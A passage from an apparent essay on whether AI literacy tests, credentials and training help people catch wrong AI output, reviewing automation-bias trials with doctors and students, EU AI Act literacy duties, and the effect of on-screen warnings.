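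It is less clear whether this makes a better exam. Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, used a variant of the scheme to re-mark 935 exam results from medical students in Tehran. Of the 141 fails under ordinary marking, 34 became passes when certainty counted, and 85 of the 794 passes became fails, so the marking method changed about one result in eight. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of who deserved to pass. The exams also didn't count toward the students' progress, so the results show little about how people would rate their certainty when a qualification was at stake.

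Rashidi's team worries that heavy penalties make students too cautious. If some people are more willing than others to say they are certain, scores will partly reflect that willingness. But the team also cites Tweed and colleagues, who found that wrong answers given with high certainty were more likely to be unsafe in practice than wrong answers given with less. That is a good reason to care about confident errors, although evidence linking candidates' certainty marks to their later work would be stronger.

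### Candidates who expect a problem

An AI exam could borrow several of these ideas. Nursing candidates save time by answering six questions about one patient. Claims candidates could similarly judge several drafts against one long policy, so they could make more than a handful of judgments in an hour. Deducting marks for wrong choices would stop candidates from passing by rejecting every draft, provided at least half the drafts are right. Under the rule for linked answers, someone who rejects the burst-pipe letter because of its tone would get no credit. Certainty marks could show whether a handler knows which drafts to check against the policy.

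Still, the candidate is reading about a situation that somebody has already identified as a problem. In the morphine case, a nurse has counted the patient's breaths and written the number down. On a ward, the hard part may be deciding to check on someone who seems to be sleeping peacefully. The pilot's scenario also stops just when a decision is due, whereas real weather can worsen so gradually that no moment stands out. If an exam showed the burst-pipe letter with the question "Which part needs follow-up?", the candidate would already know that something needed follow-up, and noticing that is half the handler's job.

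The skepticism research suggests that this changes who does best on the exam, which matters more than making it easier for everyone. The International Federation of Accountants' summary *Research Insights Auditor Professional Skepticism Part III* describes an experiment by Robinson and colleagues. When the situation became riskier, auditors who were less skeptical by temperament increased their skepticism more than those who were already highly skeptical. Koch's team similarly argues that an obvious risk of fraud puts all auditors on guard and hides the differences between them.

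Suppose one claims handler normally checks 80% of the AI's letters against the policy and another checks 20%. In an exam where they know some letters are wrong, both check every one, and they get the same score if they know insurance equally well. At work, the first handler stops about four times as many wrong letters. Airlines address a similar problem by putting surprise events into simulator sessions, but the written tests described here have no equivalent.

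## What AI credentials ask and what AI literacy scores predict

Workers who want to prove their skill with AI can choose from many credentials. Many issuers use Credly, the education company Pearson's digital badge platform. Salivio (2026) reports in *Pearson Credly passes 150 million digital credentials* that organisations issued more than six million AI-related badges there in the 12 months to November 2026. That was up 125% in one year and 506% in two, so the number was probably about one million in 2024. AI badges make up roughly a fifth of everything issued on Credly, based on its recent average pace, and prompt engineering is among the most common skills.

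### OpenAI's courses and other AI badges

In December 2025 OpenAI (2025) launched its first certification courses and said it wanted to certify 10 million Americans by 2030. Employers including Walmart and Accenture piloted the introductory course, AI Foundations. It ran inside the company's ChatGPT, which taught the material, hosted the practice and gave feedback. This is a convenient but odd way to learn when to doubt an assistant, because an assistant that makes a mistake may also fail to detect that the learner missed it.

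AI Foundations is now one of the free courses in OpenAI Academy, where passing earns a badge. OpenAI says on its help page that these badges are not certifications and don't guarantee eligibility for certification, which is a separate scheme with its own app in ChatGPT. The course takes 60 to 75 minutes. Each Academy test has 10 to 20 questions from a bank of 50 and a pass mark of 80%, and anyone who fails can retake it with a new random selection of questions.

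A small question bank with unlimited retakes doesn't filter out many people. Someone who knows the answers to 35 of the 50 questions is well short of the standard, but would pass a 10-question test 36% of the time. Over three attempts, their chance of passing rises to 74%, even if they learn nothing in between. They would probably learn something, since they would see about half the bank. Such a test is fine for getting people to study, but not for deciding who may approve the assistant's work on their own.

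OpenAI may hold its full certifications to a higher standard. At the launch it said they would involve further courses and a hands-on project, and that Coursera, Credly and ETS, a testing organisation with decades of experience in this area, would help with "psychometric rigor". But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any validity results, so outsiders can't tell whether the certification predicts anything about people's work. The launch announcement cited research showing that workers with AI skills earn about 50% more, but, as with auditors, higher pay doesn't show that those workers catch more mistakes.

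Other issuers require quite different amounts of work. Certiport's *Critical Career Skills* page advertises a certification exam in generative AI. NCCE's *AI Ready. Educator Led* offers teachers a credential that takes about an hour. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, launched a longer course for teachers in October 2026 with a university and a school district in Missouri.

| Credential | What the candidate does | Published aim |
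|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Academy, AI Foundations | Takes a course of 60 to 75 minutes and passes a quiz | Write clearer prompts, review outputs, use AI responsibly |
| Certiport, Generative AI Foundations | Passes an exam | Understand generative AI, its uses and how to manage it responsibly |
| NCCE, AI Literacy Credential | Takes an online course of under an hour or joins a 60-minute webinar | Build AI literacy |
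| Scale AI, Fundamentals of AI for Educators | Completes a 12-hour course and makes a classroom resource | Use AI effectively and ethically in teaching |

Most of these aims concern how to operate AI tools or general knowledge about AI. Writing clearer prompts is tool operation, and so is building a repeatable workflow, which OpenAI teaches in its next course. Certiport's exam mainly covers general knowledge. Scale AI's classroom resource shows that a teacher can make something useful with AI, which is also mostly tool operation.

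Some of OpenAI's objectives do include discernment. AI Foundations covers reviewing outputs, the course for college students covers reviewing responses critically, and a course on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, covers verifying changes to code. But a quiz could cover "review outputs" by asking only whether people should check an AI summary against the original. A short quiz at the end of an hour-long course probably does no more than that, since questions that ask people to judge an actual output take much longer.

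OpenAI also teaches developers to build tests for AI applications and work out why they fail. That skill is valuable, but it concerns an application's overall performance rather than discernment.

### A partner who used AI to pass an AI test

Some staff at KPMG's American firm cheated on training tests by getting answers from colleagues. A partner at KPMG Australia used AI instead, uploading the materials from an internal course on using AI to a platform that helped answer the test. The firm fined the partner A$10,000 and required a retake, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026).

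HCAMag's *KPMG partner fined over AI exam breach* adds that the partner is a registered company auditor who used AI for one question. KPMG had introduced new monitoring tools in 2024 and found 28 cases of AI-related misconduct in the financial year.

The partner gave the assistant the source documents and let it answer from them, which is good practice and might well have earned credit on a question about how to use an assistant. So the partner knew something about operating the tool, but the firm couldn't learn from the score whether the partner would notice a wrong answer.

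### What EU law requires

Some employers buy AI training because the law requires them to do something about AI literacy. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act applies both to companies that supply AI systems and to those that use them at work. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that companies originally had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, replaced this with a duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy, without having to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

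Lawmakers said they made the change because a strict duty didn't suit every company and put an extra burden on small ones in particular. This probably reduces demand for real tests. Under the old wording, a cautious employer might have wanted evidence that staff had reached a sufficient level, but training attendance records may well be enough now. The European Commission must still publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must recommend common objectives, so expectations could rise again.

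The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. AI literacy in this sense is closest to general knowledge about AI.

The Act requires more of people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and support them. The July amendment left this wording unchanged, as the text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. But the Act doesn't define competence, and Article 26 doesn't specify how an employer should establish it.

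Article 14 requires suppliers to design the systems so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe responsibility for automation bias as unevenly divided between suppliers and users of AI, and expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. Awareness also doesn't guarantee that anyone will catch an error.

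The July amendment also left the wording of Article 14 unchanged, but it postponed the high-risk rules. The rules for uses such as hiring now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products apply from August 2028. The Commission may also relax Article 14 for some products if other EU safety law protects people equally well. These rules probably don't cover the insurer's claims assistant, because the Act's high-risk list includes insurance only for pricing and risk assessment in life and health cover. If the insurer operated in the EU, its main duty on staff skills would therefore be the softened Article 4.

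### Three ways to measure AI literacy

Researchers have been trying to measure AI literacy for several years, mostly with one of three types of instrument. The most common is the self-rating scale, on which people say how far they agree with statements about themselves. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, for example, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave teachers the statement "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." Such a scale is cheap and quick to use, but it doesn't score answers as right or wrong.

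Knowledge tests do have right answers. One question in a widely used test by Hornberger and colleagues is "Which of the following interdisciplinary research fields is also a subfield of AI?" The answer is natural language processing, and the alternatives include blockchain and bioinformatics. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) quote this question in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*. They gave the test to US Navy trainees and found parts of it out of date. One question was based on the assumption that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems, and another on the assumption that AI can't understand irony.

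A task-based test asks people to do something with AI and scores the result. In one of Bogart's tasks, participants sent a robot on three-minute runs through an enclosed space to photograph objects such as footballs, then labelled the pictures and used them to train an image-recognition model. The score reflected how well the model balanced finding the objects with avoiding false detections. This task is much closer to real work, but it requires a robot and much of a day.

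All three types can produce an "AI literacy score", so readers could naturally assume that people who do well on one do well on the others.

### Teachers who rated themselves

Zhang's team tested this assumption with Taiwanese schoolteachers and trainee teachers in February 2025. They analysed answers from 288 people who had rated their own AI literacy and taken a multiple-choice test based on classroom situations. One question asked which of four tasks called for a high "temperature", a setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The correct answer was brainstorming new character designs for a video game, because the other tasks needed accuracy more than variety.

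Teachers' self-ratings were only weakly related to their test scores. The researchers split the self-ratings into four areas and the test into three, and the correlations between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Assuming bell curves, as in the comparison of hiring methods, a teacher in the top half on self-rating had a 52% to 58% chance of being in the top half on the test. Random error in short tests lowers correlations, but the standard correction raises the highest one only to about 0.32. Teachers' ratings of how well they could evaluate AI predicted test scores no better than their other self-ratings did, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.17.

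Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. When the researchers grouped teachers by similar patterns of answers, 43 had rated themselves highly but scored low, and 59 had rated themselves low but scored about average.

Earlier AI courses didn't clearly help teachers judge their own AI literacy. Among the 186 teachers with some earlier AI literacy education, 75 fell into a group that rated itself slightly above average but scored average or below. No such group appeared among the 102 teachers without that education. Zhang's team still concludes that earlier learning goes with more balanced self-assessment, partly because only the untrained teachers included a group that rated itself low and scored low, though the teachers in that group seem to have judged themselves fairly accurately.

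These groups come from statistically sorting quite small samples, and teachers who take AI courses may have been more confident to begin with. So the result doesn't show that courses make people overconfident, but it does give employers a reason not to rely on self-ratings after a course.

The multiple-choice test also has limits. Knowing which task suits a high temperature setting is knowledge of how to operate the tool, and nobody checked whether high scorers were better at spotting wrong output. The study shows only that the two instruments measure different things.

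### The Navy trainees

Bogart and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked whether general AI literacy tests reflect what people learn in training and predict how they do on practical tasks. They taught a six-week robotics course for the US Navy to two groups of 13 trainees, the first in mid-2024 and the second in March 2025. Six lessons covered the use of AI, including data quality, bias and how to tell when a system is failing. The trainees practised on simulated systems.

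The first group took Hornberger's test with one question removed. The researchers then dropped 17 questions they considered esoteric, outdated or off topic, and wrote 13 new ones. The second group took the revised version. In one question, test takers had to identify the false statement about generative AI, which was that it deeply understands the content it generates.

Trainees' scores on short quizzes about each lesson rose significantly, but they took the same quiz before and after the lesson, so some of the gain may come from having seen the questions. On the general tests, neither group improved significantly (p = 0.165 for the first group and 0.28 for the second). The second group's scores on questions about handling data fell, perhaps because the lessons had trainees work with data without teaching the terminology.

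With 13 people, only a large improvement would reliably show up. The first group's result may rest on even fewer, since according to the paper's text only three trainees retook the test after a scheduling mishap, though its timetable lists 12. These results therefore don't show that general AI literacy tests can't detect training.

The second group then took part in a competition alongside five early-career military intelligence specialists who hadn't taken the course. Besides the robot task, participants photographed scenes to build a set of training images for robots that detect intruders, and explained their choices in writing. They also took a multiple-choice quiz of naval scenarios. In one scenario, an AI model predicts landing gear failures, and the engineers' reports used to check it contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue". The question is how this affects the model, and the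 right answer is that the inconsistent labels may make it hard for the model to learn useful patterns.

The researchers had meant the quiz as just another event. When they compared the results, it predicted two of the other three tasks better than the general literacy test did:

| Task | Correlation with the general AI literacy test | Correlation with the scenario quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Building a set of training images | 0.51 | 0.39 |
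| Explaining the choices in writing | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Training a model with the robot's pictures | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Only ten people had a full set of results, so the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.61 runs from slightly below zero to about 0.9. The paper calls two of the quiz's correlations significant, but a correlation of 0.61 among ten people just misses the usual threshold. The quiz's advantage on the robot task, 0.61 against 0.43, could easily be due to chance. Its advantage on the written explanations is harder to attribute to chance, though one such result among three tasks isn't very surprising.

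The general test didn't do badly either. Its two correlations, 0.43 and 0.51, are about as high as the average of 0.40 between job knowledge tests and job performance in Sackett's comparison of hiring methods. Both could easily be due to chance, but so could the low correlation of 0.24. There is too little data to show that general AI literacy tests fail to predict practical work.

The study has other gaps. The trainees took the scenario quiz only after the course, so nobody knows whether it would have detected what they learned. The researchers can't say whether the quiz did well because of its naval setting or because it asked people to reason about a problem instead of recalling facts. The practical tasks involved collecting pictures, labelling them and explaining choices, but none required trainees to notice that an AI system had given a wrong answer.

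It is still plausible that scenario questions predict practical skill better than general ones do. This fits the evidence on doctors, whose scores on clinical questions predicted disciplinary action, while their basic science scores added nothing to the prediction. Testing the idea would take a study with a few hundred people. An AI exam built on scenarios would also have to include outputs to judge, because in the landing gear question candidates are told what is wrong with the data and only have to identify the consequence.

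### Does higher AI literacy mean better reliance?

The studies closest to the claims handler's situation compare people's AI literacy with what they do when an assistant gives them advice. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 computing students 14 programming problems, each with a chatbot's recommendation. Eight recommendations were sound, and six contained deliberate mistakes, such as a faulty loop condition or a missing bracket. The students could follow or ignore each recommendation.

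Before starting, the students rated their own knowledge of programming and of AI. Those who rated their programming knowledge higher relied on the chatbot more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37). Self-rated AI literacy was not significantly correlated with over-reliance or under-reliance.

Programming knowledge mainly reduced under-reliance, so this is weaker evidence than it seems for testing people on their own subject instead of on AI. Students who rated their programming knowledge higher were less likely to reject sound advice (a correlation of −0.44), but no measure taken beforehand, including programming knowledge, significantly predicted who would follow bad advice. With 50 students, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size was about 0.39 or larger. Each student also saw only six faulty recommendations, so the measure of over-reliance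 was crude. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from knowledge of either programming or AI.

Students' opinions of the chatbot afterwards were more informative. Those who had followed more of its bad advice trusted it more (a correlation of 0.44) and were more satisfied with it. In an employer's satisfaction survey, the staff who miss the most of an AI tool's errors could therefore give it the highest ratings. The students did have some awareness of their over-reliance, since their own ratings of it correlated with their actual over-reliance at 0.36.

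*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Christopher Koch, 2026) summarises two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues on how well people judge their own work when they use AI. In the experiments, 246 and 452 people solved logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. With a language model's help, people in the smaller experiment scored about three points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about four points. The weakest performers normally overestimate themselves most, but with AI that pattern flattened or disappeared, so that strong and weak performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts.

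Fernandes's team also found that people who rated their AI literacy higher judged their own performance less accurately. Someone who feels sure of an AI-assisted answer has little reason to check it, so overestimating a score is related to accepting a wrong output, though the two aren't the same.

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), people who rated their own AI literacy higher tended to rely more on AI. In the experiment, 407 British adults decided on a budget for flood defences in a fictional city. They read the experts' recommendation and made a decision, then talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% changed their minds, depending on the assistant's style, compared with only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it.

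People who said they were more familiar with AI were more likely to end up siding with the assistant, although they rated it as less competent. The effect was modest (standardised coefficient 0.18). It doesn't show that they made more mistakes, because the researchers designed the scenario without a right answer. Rejecting the budget counted as reliance on the AI, whether or not the budget was sensible. Participants had nothing at stake, and self-rated familiarity with seven AI-related items is a limited measure of literacy.

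### Why the results conflict

Across these studies, self-rated AI literacy had no clear link with over-reliance, but it was associated with worse judgment of one's own performance and more deference to an assistant. The findings differ partly because the studies measured different outcomes in different people. Even studies of the same outcome could disagree, because a self-rating reflects both what people know about AI and how confident they are, and knowledge and confidence can affect reliance in opposite ways.

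Invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that self-ratings have a correlation of 0.2 with real knowledge of AI, in line with the Taiwanese teachers, and 0.5 with general confidence, and that knowledge and confidence are unrelated. Suppose also that people with more knowledge accept fewer wrong outputs, with a correlation of −0.3. The link between self-ratings and accepting wrong outputs then depends on what confidence does:

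| Correlation between confidence and accepting wrong outputs | Resulting correlation for self-rated literacy |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.11 |
| 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 |

Knowledge helps by the same amount in every row, but a researcher using self-ratings could report that AI literacy protects people, makes no difference or does harm, depending on the row. A knowledge test that correlated at 0.8 with real knowledge and not at all with confidence would give −0.24 in every row.

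Confidence could plausibly help or hurt people in deciding when to trust AI. People who trust their own judgment may reject an assistant's advice too readily. Koch cites a study of 249 people by He and colleagues, in which those who overestimated their own competence turned down AI recommendations that they should have accepted. In a survey of 319 office workers by Lee and colleagues, those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities put more effort into evaluating its output. A scale that asks people how skilled they are with AI may measure both confidence in AI and confidence in oneself.

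To explain its result, Yazan's team similarly suggests that people who rate their AI literacy highly may overrate their ability to judge the assistant's advice, though it hasn't tested this. The team also cites earlier research with objective tests, in which people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI. The self-ratings suggest the opposite, although being receptive to AI isn't the same as accepting its mistakes.

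If the insurer chose claims handlers who said they felt comfortable with AI to approve the assistant's letters, it would mostly be selecting for confidence. An objective test would be better, but so far researchers have mostly compared such tests with other tests, or with tasks that didn't require anyone to catch a mistake. None of the credentials described here comes with evidence that high scorers reject more wrong outputs.

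## Experiments in which trained people meet wrong AI output

Researchers can test whether an AI course helps people catch wrong AI answers by giving such answers to people who have taken the course and people who haven't, then comparing how the two groups respond. Some experiments include only trained people, which limits what researchers can conclude about the training.

### Forty-four doctors and three planted errors

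In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. They released it as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and later published it in the journal NEJM AI. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. By comparison, OpenAI's AI Foundations takes about an hour.

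Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside their usual reference sources. Half the doctors got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

In an invented case in the same spirit, a man of 60 has sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back, and his blood pressure differs between his arms. These are signs of a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery. The assistant discusses his age, smoking and pain, and suggests a heart attack. The advice reads well, but the blood-thinning drugs that doctors give for a heart attack could kill him.

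Three doctors marked the answers without knowing each participant's group, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating doctors shown error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those shown planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% in the planted-error group.

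These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because the second group received sound advice in half of its cases. If those doctors did as well as the other group on the three unaltered cases, they averaged about 62% on the altered ones, a drop of 23 points. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Its errors couldn't mislead the rest, so the drop was probably larger among doctors who read the wrong advice.

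### Why the trial doesn't test the training

The trial can't show whether 20 hours of AI training works, because every participant had taken the course. It randomized which doctors saw AI errors, not which doctors were trained. Trained doctors lost 14 points when they saw errors, but the trial didn't measure how many points untrained doctors would have lost. If they would have lost 25, the course prevented nearly half the harm. If they would have lost 14, it had no effect, and if they would have lost 8, it did damage.

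Qazi's team deliberately recruited doctors trained in AI to learn whether they can still be misled, and found that they can. The entry rules, as listed in FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, required at least ten hours of instruction on ChatGPT or a similar model, including hands-on practice. The result is a reason for employers not to assume that staff with a certificate will catch an AI assistant's mistakes.

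In a larger study, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. After consulting it, 65 students became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than unchanged students did. They could tell that the chatbot had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had made them more accurate. This study also had no comparison group without the lecture, so it can't show whether the lecture changed how many students got worse.

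Qazi's trial also had no group of doctors working without AI. The comparison group received correct recommendations in all six cases. A doctor who spotted every planted error would still have had to make three diagnoses without correct advice, and would probably have scored lower than a doctor who had it. The 14-point difference therefore combines the loss from believing wrong advice with the loss from not having correct advice.

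There is some evidence that believing wrong advice matters more than rejecting correct advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students that compared misleading AI explanations, correct ones and none. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Students who read misleading explanations were also about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Experienced doctors may benefit more from correct advice than novices do, so rejecting it could matter more for them.

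Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a reply to the trial. They argued that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. If a senior colleague or a textbook had suggested a heart attack, the doctors might have done just as badly. To show that people defer to AI in particular, researchers would need to give another group the same wrong suggestions under a human consultant's name.

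This is a fair criticism of the label "automation bias", but the participants still lost marks. The criticism matters more for what a course should teach. If people are vulnerable to any plausible wrong suggestion, then lessons on how language models work address the wrong problem, and learning more medicine should help more.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, down from 79.7%. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy, falling from 82.3% to 45.5%.

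For an employer, an AI assistant still differs in an important way from a mistaken colleague, because the same assistant drafts every handler's letters. If it gets clause 7 wrong once, it may do so for every customer with an extension.

### A change to the screen

In 2026 Qazi's team reported another trial, with 72 doctors who had all taken AI training, as in the first trial. It tested warning signals and cues about the assistant's accuracy, and doctors who saw them scored 7.6 points higher. The lack of an untrained group is not a drawback here because the trial was testing the cues. The gain is about half the size of the loss in the first trial, but the two trials are too different to subtract the gain from the loss.

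Other researchers have found similar effects. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), participants answered questions with the help of a system that looks up documents before it responds. Some saw no warning, some a standard warning, and some a warning tailored to the answer in front of them. The table shows the share of questions they got right.

| | No errors in the AI's answer | Low level of error | High level of error |
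|---|---|---|---|
| **No warning** | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| **Standard warning** | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| **Tailored warning** | 100% | 89% | 81% |

Tailored warnings helped a great deal when the system was wrong and did no harm when it was right, so they didn't just make people suspicious. People who saw the warnings also trusted the system more, by about two thirds of a point on a five-point scale.

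If a few words on a screen can change performance this much, a test score measures how a person performs with a particular interface. The insurer might test its claims handlers on software that highlights doubtful sentences, then buy a version that doesn't. Nobody would know whether the earlier passes were still valid. An exam board would at least have to name the interface it used and check the scores again when the interface changed.

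People can also rely on a warning instead of judging the output themselves. Suppose a warning appears on 70% of wrong letters and 10% of correct ones. A handler who holds every letter with a warning and sends the rest would stop most of the wrong letters and delay few correct ones, without opening a policy. On an exam that includes the warnings, this handler could look as good as a careful colleague. The difference would appear only on the 30% of wrong letters that have no warning, which are the ones the insurer needs a person to catch.

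Still, the employer may care more about stopping wrong letters than about who deserves the credit. A good warning reaches every handler on the day the software changes, including those who skipped the course. On present evidence I would rank it above another hour of training. But it needs testing for under-reliance as well as over-reliance, because an interface can raise the overall score without helping anyone tell correct AI output from incorrect output.

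*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* is a case of exactly that.

 

Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) decided whether to follow AI advice that was right three times in four. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw explanations and the separate advice the system drew from each type of input. People with the fuller display accepted correct advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Their overall rate of appropriate reliance was higher (66.9% against 61.8%) only because they were more willing to agree with a system that was usually right. If the advice had been wrong half the time, the same behaviour would have given nearly equal rates of 56.4% and 55.8%.

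### Consultants who learned to write prompts

In 2023 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and outside academics randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short overview of how to prompt it. GPT-4 is now several generations behind, and current models might well solve the task it failed, so the experiment is weak evidence of what AI can do today. It is still useful evidence of how people behave when they overestimate a tool.

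In the experiment, around 90% of participants improved when they used GPT-4 for a creative task, inventing new products. Their results were 40% better than those of people working without it, according to the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm. On a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's ability, people who used it did 23% worse than people who didn't.

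BCG reports that on the business problem, GPT-4 users who had received the overview did considerably worse on average than those who hadn't, even though it covered the tool's limitations as well as prompting. Participants who had heard that GPT-4 might give wrong answers still did not challenge its output.

Accepting GPT-4's answer was the mistake on that task, so the training seems to have increased over-reliance. People who had just learned to write better prompts may have expected better answers or used the tool for more of the work, but it is hard to tell from a single task. The overview did resemble today's short courses, which combine advice on prompting with a reminder that AI makes mistakes.

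A simple rule such as "always improve the AI's draft" would not have helped, because on the creative task people did best when they left GPT-4's output alone, and those who tried to improve it made it worse. Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) add in *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* that it isn't obvious which tasks suit the technology, and that its persuasiveness makes a mismatch hard to spot. The consultants needed to recognise whether a task suited GPT-4, and the overview evidently didn't teach them to.

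### Two lessons for school students

Two experiments with school students come closer to separating discernment from suspicion, because the researchers counted mistakes in both directions.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The longer one took about four minutes to read and explained how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The control text gave only a general introduction. Students then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer generated by ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers said it was about motivation.

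Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave students aged 13 to 15 at a French school a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. The students then practised predicting whether a prompt would work and judging the reply. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 students who had not attended worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the six prompts left out important information. For example, a problem might ask why an ice cube floats in water but sinks in alcohol, while the prompt asks only why ice floats. Nobody told the students that some prompts were poor.

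In the table, "wrong" means a wrong answer for the Estonian students and a poor prompt for the French students. The last column is the rate at which students accepted good material minus the rate at which they accepted bad material. A student who can't tell good from bad accepts both equally often and scores zero.

| | Accepted what was wrong | Rejected what was right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Puppart and Aru:** read about AI's limits | 48.7% | 36.8% | 14.5 points |
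| **Puppart and Aru:** control text | 55.9% | 19.1% | 25.0 points |
| **Clerc and colleagues:** workshop | 51.5% | 25.6% | 22.9 points |
| **Clerc and colleagues:** no workshop | 66.7% | 20.8% | 12.5 points |

The Estonian text made students more suspicious. They rejected nearly twice as many correct answers as the control group, a statistically significant difference. Their over-reliance fell slightly, but that could easily be chance. The gap between how often they accepted correct and wrong answers narrowed, so their discernment was, if anything, worse. The study was so small that it had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance only if the true fall was about 27 points, and it may therefore have missed a useful benefit. The researchers also dropped five students who had rushed through the text on AI's limits, which probably left a more conscientious group than the one reading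 the control text.

Rejecting a wrong answer didn't help the Estonian students much either. Across the four puzzles where ChatGPT's answer was wrong, students rejected it 69 times but found the right answer only 22 times. Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right about 17 times. A claims handler who senses that a letter is wrong but can't interpret the policy is in the same position.

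The French workshop had better results. Students who attended accepted fewer poor prompts and rejected only slightly more good ones, a difference well within chance. Sensitivity, the formal measure of discernment, did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.15), even though this pattern looks like discernment. Other behaviour improved more clearly. After accepting a poor prompt, workshop students asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, against 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's replies were correct, and their final marks were slightly higher (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3).

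Clerc's team suggests that the workshop mainly helped students act on doubts they already had. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not individuals at random, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test. If the workshop did work, practice may be the reason, since these students practised judging prompts and replies two days before being tested on it, while the Estonian students only read about the subject.

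### Why a general warning does so little

Earlier studies that Puppart and Aru cite were more encouraging. Morrill and Noetel found in 2023 that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin reduced over-reliance with a short text warning that an AI system performs worse on unfamiliar data. These studies used simulated AI systems, which may be easier to doubt than a fluent chatbot.

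The content of the text may matter as much. Chiang and Yin told people where the system was likely to fail, which gave them a reason to treat some outputs differently from others. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of people using AI advice and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that these descriptions improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task, although such evidence is still limited.

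A general warning to check the assistant's work applies equally to all forty letters in the claims handler's queue. Knowing that the assistant often misses extensions on the last page would help the handler choose which letters to open. A course could teach that kind of fact, but only about one assistant at one time, and the next update may make it obsolete.

Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify images with the help of an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. Encouraging participants to distrust the AI did not improve their performance and tended to lower it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research centre where Peters and Scharlau work. Similarly, auditors who received their skepticism scores took more action without becoming more accurate.

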